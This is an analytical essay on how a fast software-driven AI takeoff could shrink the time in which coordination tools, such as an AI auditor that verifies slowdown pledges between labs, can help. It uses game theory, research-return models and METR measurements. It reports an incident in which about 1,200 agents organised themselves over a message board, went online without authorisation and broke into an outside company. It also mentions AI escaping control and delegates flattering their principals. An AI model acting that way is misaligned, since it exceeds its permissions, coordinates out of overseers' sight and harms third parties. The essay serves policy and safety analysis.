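# How a fast AI takeoff shortens the time in which coordination tools can help

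## Coordination tools and why their timing matters

Coordination tools are AI systems that help people, companies or states reach agreements, settle disputes and check that everyone keeps their promises. The advances that make these tools possible may also make a catastrophe possible, for example by helping an attacker design a virus or by producing AI systems that people cannot control. If the tools come first, people can use them to prepare. The time they have to do so depends on the pace of AI progress. A head start that would last two years at today's pace lasts about ten weeks if progress is ten times faster.

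*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a single Saturday in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has proposed that governments work towards a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves, and he ranks it among the hardest agreements to get. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists obstacles including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump.

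Suppose two such rivals, A and B, which could be companies or states, would each rather go slowly if the other does too. Neither can see inside the other's data centres, though, and each has reason to fear that the other will promise restraint and carry on in private. Human inspectors could check, but they would remember any research plans they read.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines a way round this in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. A and B jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer, such as whether A has kept its research below an agreed limit. The auditor goes through all of A's data and asks for anything that seems missing. It then sends A and B a report with its conclusions, a judgement of how good its access was, and a note of any attempt to mislead it. The operator deletes A's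 data from the auditor's servers, and B then goes through the same audit.

Some invented numbers show why this could matter. Suppose A values the outcome at 3 if both go slowly, 2 if A races while B goes slowly, 1 if both race, and 0 if A goes slowly while B races. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will go slowly. Going slowly is then worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so going slowly is better only when p is above one half. At p = 0.4, A races, although A would prefer that nobody did. An audit that raises p to 0.9 would lead A to go slowly without changing A's preferences.

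Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harsher situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, A likes racing alone best of all. If the value of racing alone rises from 2 to 4, racing is worth 1 + 3p, which is more than the 3p from holding back, whatever A believes about B. Evidence that B is holding back then doesn't change A's choice by itself. The auditor helps only by catching A quickly, so that B can start racing again and A's advantage from cheating is short.

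Outsiders can't easily tell which of these situations the labs are in. Anthropic has said it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. The analyst firm Constellation Research quoted and mocked that pledge in *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubts that the company means it and puts the chance of any slowdown at zero. A working auditor would at least test the pledge by removing Anthropic's stated reason for not slowing down.

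The auditor must meet several requirements before it can change anything. It must detect when a company gives it falsified records or moves forbidden work to undisclosed computers. It must not leak, since no company will open its files to a machine that might pass on its trade secrets. A and B must both trust it to do these things, and building that trust takes longer than building the auditor. They must also agree on what going slowly means, which could be a cap on the computing power used for AI research or a limit on how much more capable each new model may be. Two parties would not be enough. Anthropic's own conditions, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, call for several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped.

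In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without necessarily stopping. According to the statement, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do this. So the auditor in the example does not yet exist in a usable form, and there is a deadline for building it.

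The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer change how the transition to advanced AI turns out. It may not look like a disaster at the time. It might be the month when one company's systems escape its control, or when one state gets so far ahead that it no longer has a reason to bargain. The *window* is the time between the day coordination tools become good enough to use and the point of no return. The *required time* is how long institutions need, once they have the tools, to agree, set up verification (checking that the parties do what they promised) and trust the results. If two parties need eighteen months and the window is six, even a perfect auditor would come too late to help them.

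### The kinds of tool

Forethought describes six technologies, ordered roughly by how achievable they look with present AI. Four of them are directly relevant to a deal like the one between A and B.

The first tool on the list is *facilitation*, in which an AI system privately interviews each member of a group of three to 300 people at a time that suits them. It maps where they agree and disagree, proposes a next step, collects complaints and revises the proposal until most people can accept it. This is faster than a meeting because the interviews happen in parallel, while a meeting has to hear one speaker at a time. Forethought thinks this is fairly feasible now and points to the Habermas Machine of 2024, an AI mediator that participants found useful. People lying to the system or slipping it hidden instructions are still open problems, but neither looks serious enough to make the tool unworkable.

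In *automated negotiation*, each party has an AI delegate that learns what its principal wants and checks in only about important matters. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator, which can receive confidential information from both sides without sharing it and searches for deals that everyone would accept. This helps when a good deal exists but neither side dares reveal the facts needed to find it. However, impossibility theorems imply that a mediator cannot always make honesty the best policy without giving up many good deals, so designers can only hope to make lying rarely worthwhile. Forethought rates parts of the problem as quite hard. Nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes talks would need, or guarantee that a delegate serves its principal's real interests instead of flattering them. Low-stakes versions are already possible, and one suggested pilot is a negotiation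 over the office thermostat.

In *arbitration*, the parties agree in their contract to send any dispute to an AI adjudicator. Before signing, they confirm that the system has understood the terms. If a dispute arises, it gathers documents, interviews both sides, considers how people with different viewpoints would judge the matter and gives a reasoned decision, which it can enforce by releasing money from escrow. Either side can pay to appeal, ultimately to a human court. Most of the benefit comes from deals that people now avoid because a dispute would cost too much. Current models can do basic versions of most of these steps, but they have poor judgement in serious cases and struggle to weigh conflicting evidence about physical events. No one can yet prove that such a system is neutral.

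*Confidential monitoring and verification*, the auditor's job, stands last of the six. Forethought calls it technologically difficult because the valuable versions need very high reliability, and suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits. More ambitious versions would let both parties check that the hardware really runs the program they agreed on and cannot smuggle data out. (The remaining two technologies introduce people who would gain from knowing each other and help citizens check their institutions' public claims against internal records.)

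A and B would get these tools in an unfortunate order. Facilitation could help their leaders understand each other within the year, but neither side could yet see what the other is doing. The tool that would let them act on each other's promises is the hardest to build, and Forethought adds that diplomats will probably adopt such tools more slowly than businesses. It also warns that confidential coordination can help price-fixing rings and coup plotters, so speeding up every version of the technology would be a mistake.

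### Where the timing argument comes from

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for speeding up the development of useful AI tools. They accept that companies will build most valuable AI applications soon after the underlying models allow it, but markets take time and leave gaps. Extra effort might bring an obviously profitable application forward by only weeks or a few months. The gain could be many months or even years for an application that few people would pay for or have imagined, and treaty verification looks like one of these. Their central claim is that even a small speed-up can matter a great deal when AI advances quickly, because it can make a protective capability arrive before the matching risky one instead of after it. They add that one group can usually speed up a good tool by itself, whereas delaying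 a dangerous capability tends to need wide agreement.

The claim about order is right, but A and B also need enough time to use the auditor once it arrives. Suppose that a usable auditor would arrive ten months from now and a dangerous capability in eight. Speeding up the auditor by three months would put it first by one month. If the capability brings the point of no return with it, A and B have that month to sign an agreement, install the system and learn to trust it. A month is plenty for some tools, because a single lab can switch them on by itself, but an agreement between rivals is about the worst case for such a short lead.

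In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, bringing many decisions that are hard to reverse. To illustrate, they imagine the years since 1925 passing ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project then starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

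MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, history would simply run faster along the same course. But people and institutions do not speed up with the technology. The effect is the same as if events kept their usual dates but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They apply this to treaties, which can take years to negotiate. Even superintelligent AI might not speed up negotiations dramatically, so they may have to start years before anyone needs the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that order matters, since getting AI that can help with a problem a few months sooner could mean it arrives before the problem does.

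How much time coordination tools have to help depends on the speed of the *takeoff*, meaning how long AI takes to go from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. The version that worries people most is a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software and each improvement speeds up the next, with no additional chips needed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain that software is the fast route because a lab can put a better AI system back to work on research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. On their more radical assumptions, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of fully automating AI R&D.

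They also give a reason to think that protection will lag. A virus copies and spreads itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into one arm at a time, so defenders can fall behind even if AI speeds up the design of both. A treaty is more like the vaccine, because people have to put it in place. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance, including by readying tools to verify agreements that pace AI progress, and activate those preparations as evidence comes in.

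The *capability lead* measures how far coordination tools are ahead of dangerous capabilities, in years of AI progress at a stated reference pace, such as the pace of recent years. A lead of one year means that at this pace the tools would be ready a year before the dangerous capabilities. The measure does not change with the speed of the takeoff, so in a fast takeoff the lead can still be one year even though the tools are ready much less than a calendar year ahead.

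### The hope that coordination comes first

Some people expect AI to improve coordination before it can take over its own development, and a few speak of a "coordination explosion". Language models are already good at turning scattered, messy information into something people can use and getting it to whoever needs it. If those abilities spread through companies, ministries and public debate, people might become far better at acting together well before that point. They might then choose a slower takeoff, which would give coordination tools more time to help.

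Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) develops this idea more carefully by contrasting several paths. On the "silent" path, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion, and institutions much like today's have to respond. On the "epistemics first" path, people already use AI to find information, make decisions and coordinate before the explosion, and large-scale agreement may have become feasible. Forethought doubts the silent path because technology seldom moves in big jumps, present systems already seem close to causing large changes, and people can adopt a new tool quickly once it is good enough. It also thinks deliberate effort could change the order in which AI's effects arrive. It holds these views tentatively and acknowledges that AI widely used in public life could mislead people as easily as inform them.

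The hope that coordination tools will arrive in time is strongest if models master everyday information long before anything dangerous, but in hacking this did not happen. In a 2026 incident that Chan and colleagues recount, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work through cyber tests separately organised themselves over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, an outside AI company. At the time, the labs were still asking for tools to help them coordinate. The incident does not refute the hope, since a dangerous capability in one field falls well short of a point of no return. But it shows that harmless and harmful uses are arriving together, while a treaty auditor is still among the last tools expected.

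Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt may be right that a push could make the auditor available sooner, and the optimists may be right that easier tools will make it simpler to adopt. But A and B would still have to draft their agreement, install the auditor and come to trust it before they lose control of the outcome, and they may not have enough time.

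## How fast a software-driven takeoff could be

The time that A and B have depends on how fast an AI lab improves its systems once AI can do the lab's research. Researchers there clean data, run experiments, fix code and find training methods that get more out of the same chips. When an AI system can do this as well as a top human expert, the lab can run many copies of it at once. The copies find improvements that let the next system do the same work with less computing power, or do it better. The lab can then run more copies, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and these build the system after that.

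Chan and colleagues estimate how much AI labor would be available in the first round of this loop. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. Models that worked for up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks produced about 500,000 tokens each, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, OpenAI could still run the equivalent of two million, while a leading lab employs a few thousand people. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's, but the first ones may cost more.

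Two million extra researchers would not make research hundreds of times faster, because many would pursue the same ideas, the easy improvements would run out, and experiments would have to wait for chips. The feedback loop speeds up only if each improvement adds more research labor than the next improvement requires.

### Returns to research effort

Economists who study innovation have a standard formula for this. Let A be the quality of a lab's software and E the amount of research labour. The speed of improvement is then

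dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling their number less than doubles the speed, and λ is below 1. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of software quality is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

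The *returns to research effort*, r, are λ divided by β. This is the number of times software quality doubles when a lab doubles its total research. At r = 1.4, doubling total research doubles software quality 1.4 times, which is more than the lab needs to double its research again, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.7, each doubling of research improves software by less than the next doubling requires, so progress slows even though machines do all the research.

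Small differences in r greatly change how fast software improves. Suppose software quality takes 4.5 months to double at first, and β is 1.01. At r = 1.4, the second doubling takes 3.4 months, and nine doublings, which make the software about 500 times better, take 17 months. At r = 1, every doubling takes 4.5 months, and nine take more than three years. At r = 0.7, nine take about nine years. r cannot stay above 1 forever, because software must eventually reach the physical limits of what a chip can do.

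### What the estimates show

Nobody has seen a lab run without human researchers, so estimates of r come from historical data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose figures Chan and colleagues use, compared how fast algorithms improved with how fast the research workforce grew, measuring the workforce as everyone who had published a paper in the field. Their central estimates for three branches of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated 0.83 for computer chess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents these alongside its own estimate for the cost of running language models.

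| Field | Source | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Cost of running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models, the most relevant field, lies wholly above 1, but that estimate may be too high. Labs bought far more chips over the same years, so some of the gain that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may have come from the chips. If so, r would be lower in a lab whose stock of chips stays fixed. Other errors bias most estimates downward, because they leave out improvements that labs make after a model's main training run and treat a brilliant AI researcher as worth only a certain number of mediocre ones.

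Chan and colleagues expect the pace to increase tenfold within about a year and a half if r holds up. This estimate comes from averaging Ho and Whitfill's three branches, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, the growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

One of these inputs, the λ of 1.40, looks odd. It means that doubling the research staff more than doubles the speed of research, but λ is meant to capture wasted and duplicated effort, and Tadepalli caps it at 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The delay is modest, and the larger worry is still whether r is above 1.

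Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, and all the acceleration in their model comes from the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect a sudden jump in addition to the loop. They imagine a lab that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They keep the number of chips constant and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the unknown quantities at random many times and counts how often each outcome occurs.

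Davidson and Houlden's results depend on three quantities. They assume the first jump makes software progress between 2 and 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They draw r from between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gives about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating after the jump. They also assume software can become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits, which corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. They acknowledge that these estimates involve a fair amount of guesswork and that massive uncertainty remains.

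They find about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, the time it took to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, fit into one year or less. The chance for at least ten years of progress is about 20%. For four months instead of a year, the chances fall to about 40% and 10%. Ten years of progress in four months is a thirtyfold pace, and they think keeping that up for a whole year would need a major change in how people build AI.

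Much of the 60% comes from the jump, so it depends less on r than the 20% does. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and extra chips the other half. If software improves eight times as fast for a year without accelerating further, it makes eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of overall AI progress. Ten years of AI progress in one would require software to improve 20 times as fast on average, so the jump must be very large or r must stay above 1 for a long time. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 therefore has good reason to doubt the 20%, but less reason to doubt that AI progress could run several times faster for a while.

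The simulation also leaves out any pause to understand new systems, check that they are safe or take legal advice. An agreement between A and B to go slowly would aim to introduce such pauses.

### What could hold the loop back

Researchers need chips to test new ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Based on the limited data, Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, extra AI researchers soon run out of chips to test their ideas, and software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms alone don't solve this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. If small experiments are enough to predict what will work at large scale, most of the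 problem goes away. Researchers have already extrapolated successfully from very small models, but nobody knows how far such extrapolation can go. This is probably the most important open question about the software feedback loop.

**Data.** The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, labs have partly avoided this limit by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones a computer can check. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can change some code and quickly see whether a model trains faster. Biology suits it much less because checking requires laboratory work. The feedback loop in AI research could therefore continue while slower experiments delay progress in other sciences.

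**Tasks that AI cannot do.** The formula above assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much work each chip does on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because efficiency alone leaves research limited by the tasks that still need people, while capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

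Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold, and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above it. When he draws the inputs at random from the ranges in the literature, an explosion occurs in 49% of draws. He warns that this is not a probability, because the data are noisy and describe the past. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurement would resolve more of the disagreement than further theory. His model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so it cannot show whether the need for chips would stop an explosion that his two conditions allow.

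The largest training runs can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling of software quality takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Doublings this fast are possible only if one run can deliver several of them, or if labs find most of their gains without retraining, for example by improving a finished model.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, bases his analysis on the *generation time*, the time the loop takes to go round once. In the smooth formula, any r above 1 sends software quality to infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this happens because the formula treats improvement as continuous. Real improvements come in steps, and a finite number of steps can never add up to infinity, however large each one is. Reaching infinity by a definite date would require the time per step to shrink toward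 zero. For instance, if the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each doubling halves the time to the next, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord doubts that generation times can shrink like that. He expects growth to accelerate while AI takes over the slow human parts of the work, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off. This is less dramatic than a singularity, but it is little comfort to A and B. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times faster, every year would bring a decade of progress.

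His analysis also means that nobody can prove from a few months of data whether an explosion has begun. If a process's growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30% a month, it may be heading for a singularity, or the rate may be about to level off. Measurements still count as evidence, but governments that wait for certainty before acting will not get it from the growth curve.

### What METR has measured

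The main measurement so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, chips, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with well-defined goals. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.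 Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs do.

The *pace multiple*, written m, is how many times faster AI progresses than at a chosen reference pace. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic has reached m = 2 relative to the 2024–2025 pace. Davidson and Houlden use the 2020–2024 pace as their reference, so their multiples aren't directly comparable with METR's.

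The share of the doubling that is due to AI matters more for the takeoff than the doubling itself. METR guesses that this share is about 80%, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

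Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of the missing evidence was open to more than one interpretation. The published benchmark scores show an acceleration under every analysis METR tried, but an acceleration of 1.1 times would be barely noticeable. The case for a clear doubling, mostly from AI, rests largely on METR's judgement of documents that outsiders cannot read.

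In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger boost to research labour. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Only part of AI progress comes from software, so software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Research needs chips as well as labour, and if the two matter about equally, labour must be multiplied by roughly the square of the software speed-up, which means four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty. Because ideas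 have been getting harder to find, she puts the increase needed today at about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

Cotra's rule also gives a rough check on Davidson and Houlden. The square root of their 900-fold increase in labour is 30, near the top of the 2-to-32 range they allow for the first jump. But the rule assumes that labour can substitute for chips, so if Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic case is right, the rule will overstate what a huge AI workforce could do.

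Other evidence from inside Anthropic is weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that the increase still implies researchers more than doubled their output, though he notes that some colleagues disagree. Chan and colleagues cite a better indicator of how close full automation is. In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people giving it no more than broad oversight, and by August that share had reached 26%.

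METR also tracks the *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon chart with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

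Choosing what to work on next is a large part of research, so the weakness in judgement matters more for the takeoff than another doubling of the horizon would. Tadepalli's results are consistent with this. He assumed that the horizon doubles every 131 days, but uncertainty about this rate explains almost none of the uncertainty about an explosion in his model.

### Fast forecasts and sceptical replies

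Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, largely accepts METR's findings. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He notes that a twofold speed-up puts events several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that many readers thought too fast. He sees no bottleneck and says simple extrapolation leaves less than a year before full RSI, although the estimates could be wrong and the labs could choose to stop. Cotra also says that the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Chan and colleagues forecast slower progress. Based on recent trends, they tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will handle research projects that take people months.

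Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that these extrapolations use the wrong data. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the length of tasks AI can complete in their own daily work. At an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100 against both companies' figures. Naam adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. He thinks real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and METR's results on judgement fit that explanation. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

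Naam's numbers seriously undermine dates for superintelligence read off a benchmark chart. They weaken the case for a fast takeoff less, because it depends more on growth rates than on levels. A horizon that is 33 times too long is about five doublings ahead of reality. If real-world horizons doubled every four months, as in METR's original chart, the forecast dates would be about 20 months too early. The slower growth since June is stronger evidence against a fast takeoff, but it covers only four months. In Tadepalli's baseline, capability rather than efficiency would prevent an explosion only if the horizon took more than about fifteen months to double.

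Other sceptics accept that AI will automate research but expect the acceleration to be brief. Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that a software explosion could last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is roughly one year of progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden expect several further factors of ten. The two sides disagree mostly about whether labour can replace chips and how much further software can improve, and nobody has measured either well.

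Many sceptics put more weight on delays outside the labs. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. That is a good reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than the software. But these delays help A and B less, since a lab uses a new system for its own research first and doesn't need outside customers to adopt it. Slow adoption could even leave A and B worse off, because the auditor they are waiting for is one of the tools the rest of the world would be slow to adopt.

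## How a lead in capability turns into months

A and B will draft, sign and install in calendar time, but a capability lead is a distance along the path of AI progress. How many months it is worth depends on how fast AI moves along that path. Write G for the lead, in years of progress at the reference pace, and m for the pace multiple. AI that progresses m times as fast as the reference gets through G years of progress in G/m years, so

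window = 12G/m months

Suppose a usable auditor arrives two years of progress before the capability that brings the point of no return, so that G is 2.

| Pace multiple m | Window when G = 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months |
| 2 | 12 months |
| 3 | 8 months |
| 10 | 2.4 months |

METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at twice the 2024–2025 pace. At that speed, the two-year lead amounts to only one year, if the lead is also measured at the 2024–2025 pace.

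### A pace that keeps rising

A constant multiple is the easy case. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, AI does all the research, r stays above 1, and software quality doubles faster each time. The equation has a simple consequence. The time that software would need to double at its current speed shortens by the same amount every month (about eight days, on their central values) until it reaches zero. If that happens after T years, the pace multiple after t years is

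m = 1/(1 − t/T)

T follows from their estimate that progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about a year and a half. At that point t/T must equal 0.9, so T is 20 months. Progress is 1.4 times as fast as at the start after six months, 2.5 times after a year, and 20 times after 19 months.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) solve the same equation exactly, which gives a check on the 20-month figure. They find that growth becomes infinite after 16.65 months if software initially improves at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months. Because that rate increases, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling instead takes 4.5 months, growth becomes infinite after 19 months. Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 months is slightly later because they rounded 17 months up to a year and a half.

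At the moment when the pace multiple is m, the time left before T is T/m. Adding up the progress that AI makes from then on, and asking when it reaches G, gives

window = (T/m)(1 − e^(−G/T)) years

where e is about 2.718. The first factor is the time left, and the second is the share of it that the lead covers. For G = 2 and m = 1, the time left is 20 months and the share is 70%, so the window lasts about 14 months. If the auditor arrives when progress is already five times as fast, four months are left, and the same lead lasts 2.8.

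| Lead G | Opens at m = 1 | Opens at m = 2 | Opens at m = 5 | Opens at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.0 months | 4.5 months | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |
| 2 years | 14.0 months | 7.0 months | 2.8 months | 1.4 months |
| 4 years | 18.2 months | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| Upper limit for any lead | 20 months | 10 months | 4 months | 2 months |

Doubling the lead from two years to four adds only about four months, even when the window opens at m = 1. Doubling it again adds less than two. The share that the lead covers never reaches 100%, so no lead gives more than T/m. An auditor a century of progress ahead would give A and B less than four months if it arrived at m = 5, and a one-year lead that opened at m = 1 would give them more.

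The window could easily open late, because Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that software progress becomes eight times faster as soon as AI takes over the research. With T at 20 months, a window that opened just after that speedup would last at most two and a half months. Their lower median r of 1.2 would raise that limit to about five months.

### How far to trust these numbers

These figures are illustrative. The formula measures time from the point when AI does all of a lab's research, which no lab has reached, and it applies only if r stays above 1 and experiments don't run short of chips. It also treats all progress as software progress. If chips supply half of that progress and keep improving at their old rate, a two-year lead that opens at m = 1 lasts about 16 months instead of 14. Lowering r to 1.2 gives about 18 months. As T gets longer, the lead's duration approaches the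 24 months in the constant-pace table, so how long a small lead lasts depends much less on T than how long a large one does.

The formula must fail near T, since software cannot become infinitely good. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such formulas only against growth of a few percent a year. Researchers also have to solve some problems one after another, no matter how many researchers there are.

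Ord argues that a trip round the feedback loop will always take some minimum time, so it is more realistic to expect the pace to climb and then level off. Suppose it reaches tenfold after 18 months and stays there. A lead of eight years then lasts 23 months, compared with 19.8 under the original formula, and each further year of lead adds 1.2 months. The strict limit disappears, but a very large lead still gives little extra time. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' model, any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it, however short, prevents infinite growth. With a three-month delay, the growth rate still ends up doubling about every six months.

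If software improvements on existing chips could not reach the dangerous capability, the window would stay open until labs had built more chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has room for 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, so this would matter only for a large G.

Li and colleagues also show how uncertain T is. They replace smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times, but more often as software gets better. If each improvement raises software quality by 1%, the randomness averages out, and growth becomes infinite after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each one doubles software quality, the 90% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months, with a 14% chance that this happens within a year.

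Uncertainty about r widens the range much further. Li and colleagues draw r from a distribution that matches Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision. About a quarter of the draws are at or below 1, where no explosion occurs. Among the rest, the median date is 17 months away, but 15% of the dates are more than five years away. Twenty months is therefore a reasonable middle value, but A and B could be badly wrong in either direction if they planned around it.

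The random model gives a rule that needs no calendar date. When improvements come as doublings, the expected time left before growth becomes infinite is about 4.2 times the current doubling time, however far the process has gone. Li and colleagues calculate that a response that needs twelve months, and must be in place in time with 95% probability, has to start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. Chan and colleagues start their calculation with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so on these assumptions a twelve-month response would already be late on the first day of full automation. A dangerous capability would probably arrive before growth becomes infinite.

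Waiting for proof that progress is accelerating would use up most of the time available for coordination. Li and colleagues give an imaginary observer every advantage, including knowledge of the starting rate and of how much each improvement speeds up the next. This observer still needs nine doublings to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% error rate, which takes about 17 months on average and leaves less than two months. If progress comes in 1% steps, the observer can decide after about seven months, with ten months left.

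### Why a few weeks gain more in a fast takeoff

Fast progress shortens every window, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argue that it makes small accelerations more valuable, because more progress happens each week. Bringing the auditor forward by three weeks gains three weeks of progress at m = 1 and 30 weeks of progress at m = 10.

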